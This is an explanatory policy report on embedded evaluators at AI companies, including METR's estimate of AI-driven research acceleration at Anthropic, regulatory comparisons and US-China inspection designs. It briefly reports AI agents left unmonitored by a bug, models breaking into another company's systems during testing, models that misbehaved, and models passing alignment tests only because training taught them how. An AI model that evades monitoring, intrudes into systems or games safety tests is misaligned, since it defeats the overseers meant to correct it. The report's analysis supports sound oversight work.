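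### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

On 5 November, METR published the results of the most demanding embedded assessment so far, which examined whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, each new model could help build the next one faster, leaving people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. About nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building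 AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
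|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR did not determine which explanation was right.

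METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On its central estimate, AI would then have raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

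All this applies best to well-specified tasks whose answers a computer or a person can easily check. Nobody can tell from the test scores alone whether Anthropic's models are improving equally fast at work that is harder to judge. Even so, METR did more than repeat the company's claims, because it had seen scores for unreleased models and had chosen how to analyse them.

### The evidence readers could not see

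METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

METR could share its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. This is better than removing evidence without saying so, because readers know something important is missing, but they still can't check how METR got from the hidden evidence to its conclusion. That matters because, according to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were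 unsure how to read it.

The reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, and a faster race is one of the dangers METR was there to assess. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of redaction they are looking at. METR's role at Anthropic is close to that of the third-party inspector Coe and Vaynman proposed, and this arrangement works only if everyone else trusts METR.

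In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the public test scores as only the part of the case that METR had permission to make, and he suspects that the redacted part is stronger. METR described the redacted evidence as the most informative, which suggests that it mattered more, but readers cannot know how much more it would change their views.

### A public figure and a private one

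Embedded access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

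According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate but understated how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was of being below it. Showing this required reading both versions.

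The disagreement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in comments that Mowshowitz quoted on 9 November. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

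METR had raised similar concerns about Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". After the criticism, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that anticipated them. This is a modest but direct example of an evaluator changing what a company planned to publish.

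### What has access changed so far?

The public now has an independent estimate of how fast one leading company's research is accelerating. Before METR's assessment, it had only the company's own claims and what outsiders could infer from released models. Evaluators have also gained stronger rights to publish. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish a test of a single model, but by November it could publish a conclusion about Anthropic's whole research effort, and Anthropic could not suppress it.

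It is much harder to say whether access has changed how the companies train or release models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. They had announced this by late September, before Anthropic's new arrangement with METR and OpenAI's four pilots. Nobody yet knows whether a worrying finding from an embedded evaluator, without an incident to back it up, would have the same effect.

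Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. It is too early to tell whether the findings of OpenAI's new assessors will influence such decisions. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo Research's four months will run into 2027.

Evaluators also lack an agreed way to measure the danger. An IAEA inspector can compare missing plutonium with a "significant quantity" of 8 kg. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it how to pass. Better access gives evaluators more evidence, but they and the company can still disagree about whether that evidence justifies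 stopping.

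## Who can act on what an AI evaluator finds?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic, citing the precedent of government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that he offered desks, access badges and a right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Within days, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison, partly because bank supervisors, unlike METR's staff, work for the government.

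The comparison is reasonable for access but much weaker for what happens after an inspector finds something wrong. American bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and meat inspectors all have legal backing, but a different party has the power to stop the work in each case.

### What stands behind an American inspector

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, keeps examiners permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. Examiners write up problems as findings that the bank must fix, but only their agency can take stronger action. It can order a bank to stop a practice, remove its executives, and impose fines that can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations. An ordinary order requires a hearing unless the bank consents. If the bank is heading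 for insolvency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to lift it.

In 1991, Congress set a numerical trigger that made one part of bank enforcement nearly automatic. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document that another course would work better.

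The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close to what the AI companies now promise evaluators. The plant must also provide an office and may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. Resident inspectors report to the commission, whose senior officials can suspend a licence immediately if safety requires it and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, about a week after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart for two years.

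Often nobody at the commission has to decide anything. Each reactor's licence contains operating limits, such as how many backup pumps must be working. If the plant no longer meets a limit, its operators must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy set out in the licence.

Meat inspectors have the most direct power. Plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so an inspector's absence is enough to halt production. The inspector can also stop the production line, reject equipment or hold back a carcass, and a plant cannot legally sell meat without the inspection mark. In 2013, when budget cuts threatened to send inspectors home without pay, Congress provided the money within weeks because plants would otherwise have had to close.

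| | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector | Meat inspector | Evaluator at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | Federal law | Federal law | Agreement with the company |
| Who can order a stop | The examiner's agency | Senior NRC officials | The inspector, on the spot | The company |
| If the firm shuts the inspector out | It breaks the law | It breaks the law | Production must stop | It breaks an agreement or a public promise |

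Meat inspectors can hold this power partly because they judge one carcass at a time, and a needless stop may delay work by only a few minutes. Banks and reactors are more like frontier AI, since a mistaken order could do a great deal of harm. In both industries, Congress gave the decision to an agency rather than to the person on site.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

All of the banking powers were available when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve and California's banking regulator supervised it together. In November 2021, Federal Reserve supervisors issued six findings on how the bank managed liquidity, the cash it would need if depositors withdrew their money. In May 2022, they issued three more on its governance. That August, they lowered its rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, a mild form of enforcement that regulators normally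 keep confidential. They had not finished the memorandum when the bank failed seven months later.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. An order on 9 March would have come too late to help, but supervisors had 16 months between the first liquidity findings and the run. An order in 2022 to hold more cash or reduce the interest-rate risk might have saved the bank.

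The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, counted 31 open findings at the time of the failure, about three times as many as at similar banks. It first blamed the bank's managers. It also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the problems as the bank grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The review said that supervision had become less assertive in the preceding years, and that staff had felt pressure to gather more evidence before they acted.

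The automatic trigger did not help either. It depended on Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital, which left out most of the losses on bonds the bank said it would hold until they matured. On paper the bank was well capitalised until the run began.

Both problems could easily recur in AI oversight. Officials with power over an AI company would also be tempted to wait for one more piece of evidence, particularly if a halt could cost billions. A fixed trigger would remove some of that discretion, but it would need a good measure of danger, and AI evaluators have not agreed on one. Even bank regulators, who had centuries of bank failures to learn from, chose a number that missed this failure.

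American bank regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged them to drop these policies, citing the growing threats banks face from AI. An agency can weaken its inspectors in this way without any change in the law that gives them their powers.

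### Four places to take a serious finding

An AI evaluator has no agency to report to, so somebody has to decide in advance where a serious finding should go. Charnock and colleagues, most of them from the research centre GovAI, set out four possibilities:

| Where the finding goes | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| No formal procedure | Asks little of companies, so more may volunteer | Evaluators have nowhere to turn if the response is inadequate |
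| A senior employee responsible for safety | A named person answers for the response, and the company needs no new structure | That person may play down the finding or lack the authority to act on it |
| The board or another oversight body | Adds a second check if managers fail, and can reach people able to require action | Works only with clear thresholds and a body that is independent enough |
| A government body | Can investigate and compel a remedy even if the company disputes the finding | Brings legal and reputational risks, so fewer companies may volunteer |

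METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure. METR found a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored when other agents had started them, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. This shows that an informal arrangement can work when the fix is easy and the company wants to make it. It is little evidence of what would happen with a finding that would delay a major release.

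The easiest addition is a senior employee who is formally accountable for each recommendation. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer who could take this role. Silicon Valley Bank is a warning here too, because it failed even though its supervisors' findings reached senior managers and the board.

OpenAI has the more interesting version of the third option. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. Transluce's complete findings go to this committee, so Transluce seems to have the shortest route of any current evaluator to someone who can halt a release. The committee can act without management's consent, but it is not an outsider. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors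 also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

Charnock and colleagues name the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a possible equivalent at Anthropic. The trust's main power is to elect directors, so its influence over any particular release is less direct.

They suggest that the evaluator write a separate, largely unredacted report for escalation to government. The agreement with the company would set in advance how serious a finding must be to escalate, which body would receive the report, and what would stay redacted even then. Escalation might be limited to possible crimes and imminent dangers. This would solve one problem with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because an official could read the evidence that the public could not.

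They prefer that a finding go first to the senior employee, then to the board, and to a government only in exceptional cases. This order gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but it also adds delay, and they don't specify how serious a finding must be to move up a level. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a similar difficulty. They knew about the bank's problems and had somewhere to take them, but spent months deciding how strongly to respond.

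AI evaluators have no equivalent of the IAEA Board's duty to report non-compliance to the Security Council. But unlike the Council, a government that received an evaluator's report could enforce a decision against a company on its own territory without asking other states.

Individual evaluators may also need a way to report findings outside the agreed procedure. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality exceptions for whistleblowers and a promise by the company not to sue evaluators for good-faith work. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report dangers, but an embedded evaluator is not the developer's employee.

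### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission something close to the power to halt a release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

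The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

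This authority covers a model's availability in the EU. The Commission could use it to keep a model from European customers, but the developer could go on training the model and using it internally in California. Much of what embedded evaluators are there to examine is therefore outside this authority.

In the European system, an outside evaluator who found something alarming could take it to a scientific panel of independent experts, as far as the evaluator's agreement with the company allowed. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to an official evaluation. The Commission could also hire evaluators like METR or Apollo Research as its own experts. They would then do similar work with far more authority, because a developer that refused them access would risk a fine.

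A separate code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified outside evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI.

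Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish or report, makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to stop a model. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that policymakers know too little about AI risks to set detailed rules, so the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and generates evidence for later policy.

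An evaluator's report could be useful evidence in such a lawsuit. If METR reported that a company had ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general would have a reason to investigate and could demand documents that the company had redacted from the public version. But nothing obliges the attorney general to act, and it would be harder to show that a company had broken its framework if the framework were vague.

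New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also forbade the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that rule. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, to assess developers and publish reports. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors may therefore be more accurate there than at Anthropic.

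Illinois is the first of the three states to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers above the same $500 million threshold must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, and must publish a summary. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill. In April 2026, its founder, Miles Brundage, discussed the weaknesses of the California and New York laws with Lawfare and argued for examining whole organisations instead of one model at a time (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*).

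The Illinois audit tests whether a company has done what the law requires, including publishing a safety framework, so a company could pass and still have a dangerous model. AVERI's Carly Tryens also argues, according to MINT Research, that rules of this kind require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. The start date is also a long way off, given that METR thinks one leading company has doubled its pace of progress.

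| Measure | What sets it off | What can follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules or a serious concern about systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | A missing or misleading disclosure, an unreported incident or a broken framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues, court rules |
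| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Attorney general sues, court rules |
| Illinois SB 315 audits, from January 2028 | The calendar: one audit a year | Published summary of the audit | The developer hires the auditor |
| White House accord | Agreed dates | No legal penalty | The companies |

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. Iklé's objection to weak responses applies here, because a company that expected to earn billions from an early release could treat $1 million as a minor cost. Being sued by a state for hiding a danger might hurt it more than the fine.

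Federal law could still override state law. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill at all.

### Six signatures and a set of deadlines

Washington's main public arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord has four points, centred on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the United States is continuing to rely on self-regulation.

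The administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its officials met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant, among other things, to prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for them.

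The last commitment is weaker because each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). That committee is the closest the accord comes to a body that could act on an auditor's finding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) points out that the government has said when the companies should hire auditors but has set no date for them to finish.

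An audit can still have value when the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. But American law sets independence rules for accountants, and a public board inspects their work and can punish them. An accounting firm must disclose in writing any relationship that could reasonably bear on its independence, both before it takes on a listed company and every year afterwards. The accord provides nothing comparable. Its value will depend on whom the companies hire and whether the auditors are allowed to publish, and both should be clearer early in 2027.

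### A halt without an evaluator

The federal government has shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The concern was their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

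The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch in July. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts, however, that another government might reasonably have acted against Mythos.

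METR can publish a finding but cannot stop anything, whereas the Commerce Department stopped a release without a published standard that anyone could check its decision against. The department acted quickly, unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, but it gave other developers little idea of how to avoid the same treatment.

Legal disputes between the government and AI companies complicate the case for escalating findings to the government. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026. An evaluator who sent the government a largely unredacted report on Anthropic would be giving the company's secrets to its opponent in court. Iran complains of a similar problem with the IAEA, and in both cases the inspected party has a reason to show less. A specialised regulator with its own confidentiality rules would reduce the problem, but Congress has not created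 one.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges first objects that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges argues that under the same rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

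The financial objection is more complicated. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but Gyges estimates that its free use of their models is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

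Anthropic partly addresses this by stating that evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also uses several evaluators and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into during testing. More evaluators would make Anthropic less reliant on the judgment of one small group with many personal connections to the industry.

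METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding is. It has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and exposed the gap between the public and private versions of one, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But outsiders cannot tell whether METR was equally tough on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Government supervisors face these problems too. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Federal law does bar senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking a job at a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues discuss rotation and waiting periods as options for AI evaluators too,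 but put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest because few people have the necessary skills. They also suggest that evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings from time to time.

Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company that employs thousands. This argument is less convincing on its own. Two resident inspectors can be useful at a nuclear plant because detailed rules define what the plant must do and an agency can send specialists. METR has neither advantage, so its size matters more than it would for a government inspector.

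Gyges considers the lack of legal authority the least of these objections, but it bears most directly on who can act. Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. Amodei's pledge would make doing so embarrassing, because METR could tell the public, and a sudden expulsion would alarm people just as it would if a state shut out inspectors. But companies do abandon safety projects. Ough recalls that OpenAI created a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond publication.

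In September, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. So far, that approach does not require anyone to respond to METR's findings.

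A company can commit to acting on an evaluator's findings without waiting for a law. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta has committed to carrying out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. That promise is much easier to keep than a promise to delay a new AI model, because keeping one post online costs Meta almost nothing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered its evaluators even a limited version of Meta's commitment.

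## Could the United States and China rely on inspectors who only watch AI labs?

A promise by OpenAI or Anthropic to act on evaluators' findings would not bind a Chinese competitor. If the American government slowed its own companies down, it would want proof that China was doing the same. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes getting that proof by letting each country's inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would probably notice a banned training run at a company that admitted them, but they would be much less likely to find a small secret data centre. The plan also does not settle who would stop a violation.

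The article appeared in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their message. The two governments have been more cautious. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,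 2026). None of these steps gives either country a right to inspect the other's labs.

### What the inspectors would see

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors would work alongside staff in offices and data centres, examine equipment and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. Much of this evidence already exists, because AI companies constantly save logs of their experiments and, according to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search it for possible violations.

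The main aim is to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can oversee them. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are part of research into making models more capable. They would also monitor how long AI agents work on their own and how much computing power the company uses to run models internally.

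Other limits would apply to post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills and behaviour. Inspectors would measure the model before and after. Governments could then allow safety training or narrow scientific work while banning training that makes a model much more capable in general.

Whole-lab inspection would require more access than any outside evaluator has today, and some of the inspectors reading a company's messages and logs would work for a rival government.

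The main advantage would be speed. An inspector could see a banned job when it started, whereas the IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium metal within a month. Many employees would also have to cooperate to hide the job, and any of them might talk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. An American programme for reporting financial fraud offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

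### Who would stop a banned training run?

AI Frontiers compares the inspectors to a company's chief information security officer, who can see almost everything "without requiring the powers of an operator". But the article also says inspectors would "enforce" limits, prevent AI systems from starting training runs and "disallow the deployment of a model", none of which is possible with read-only access. Since it also describes governments as enforcing the limits, the most sensible interpretation is that inspectors would report violations and governments would act on them.

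If American inspectors in Shenzhen saw a banned training run begin, the company's managers could stop it, or Chinese officials could order them to. But if Beijing had secretly approved the run, neither would want to stop it, and the inspectors could only tell Washington. The United States could then restrict exports or let its own companies speed up again. Under the INF Treaty, each government likewise judged the other's compliance and responded on its own.

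American and Chinese inspectors might also disagree about whether a job broke the rules, since safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. AI Frontiers gives no procedure for settling such disputes. Korea's neutral inspectors had the same problem when their commission split two against two.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would let its Executive Council disable chips in data centres remotely if it could not verify compliance. The treaty would also use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors. The remote switch would work even if the host government refused to cooperate, unlike any IAEA measure. But each government would have to trust that its rivals could not take control of the switch and shut down data centres its economy relied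 on.

### Designs that reveal less

Two teams that used the Alva Myrdal Centre's arms control data proposed different starting points. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing their own labs and build an international inspectorate later. They base this partly on the finding that parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other. The finding is weak support for their proposal, because a government can regulate a company without its consent but needs another state's agreement to inspect that state.

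*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers better support for starting small. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they spread to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends setting up an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that governments can expand quickly if they become more worried.

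*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new international organisation with a network that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need for such an accusation has kept challenge inspections for chemical weapons unused.

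Their trigger would need careful calibration because cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. A host government could still turn the inspectors away, and the team does not say what would happen then. Staffing would also be difficult, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

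*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a narrower bargain. Both countries would keep developing AI but declare large training runs in advance. Labs and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and send a limited set of them to a joint secretariat. The secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other's market.

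| Design | Who checks | What prompts a closer look | Who acts on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | American and Chinese inspectors inside labs | Anything suspicious they see | Unclear, probably each government |
| Government-to-lab oversight | The home government first, an international body later | Not specified | Presumably the home government |
| Monitoring network | A new international organisation | An anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule | Not specified |
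| Shared records | A joint secretariat | A mismatch between records and chip counts | Both governments, using penalties agreed in advance |
| Draft treaty | Inspectors, cameras and sensors at data centres | Monitoring is continuous | The Executive Council, which can disable chips |

Daley expects trouble even with limited records. A government that fears revealing secrets will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

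He proposes "filterability", which means that inspectors would receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected side could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile government.

AI Frontiers argues that two governments frightened enough of AI would accept being watched without such protection. It cites the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But that precedent supports Daley better, because INF inspectors could measure a missile or watch a factory gate but could not read the designers' messages.

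### How AI compares with missiles and uranium

| | Missiles | Uranium and plutonium | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Missiles and launchers | Kilograms of material | Chips and computing used, but not danger |
| What can a copied secret do? | Help a rival design a missile, which it must still build | Help a rival design a bomb, for which it still needs material | Give a rival a working model at once |
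| Can outsiders find hidden sites? | Silos and large plants, usually | Sometimes, though inspectors missed Iraq's | Large data centres, usually; small ones, rarely |
| What does inspection give away? | Sizes, numbers and locations | Plant designs and commercial methods | Research methods, and perhaps military uses |

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that would give each advanced chip an identity number and track it from factory to destruction. Auditors could add up the chips made, subtract those destroyed, and look for the rest at declared data centres. Factories are few enough to make this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the memory those chips need. A chip count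 would also avoid the measurement error that makes a plutonium balance uncertain.

But nobody kept such a register from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, and the large data centres that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips. Auditors would therefore rely on each country's opening declaration, as the IAEA did in North Korea.

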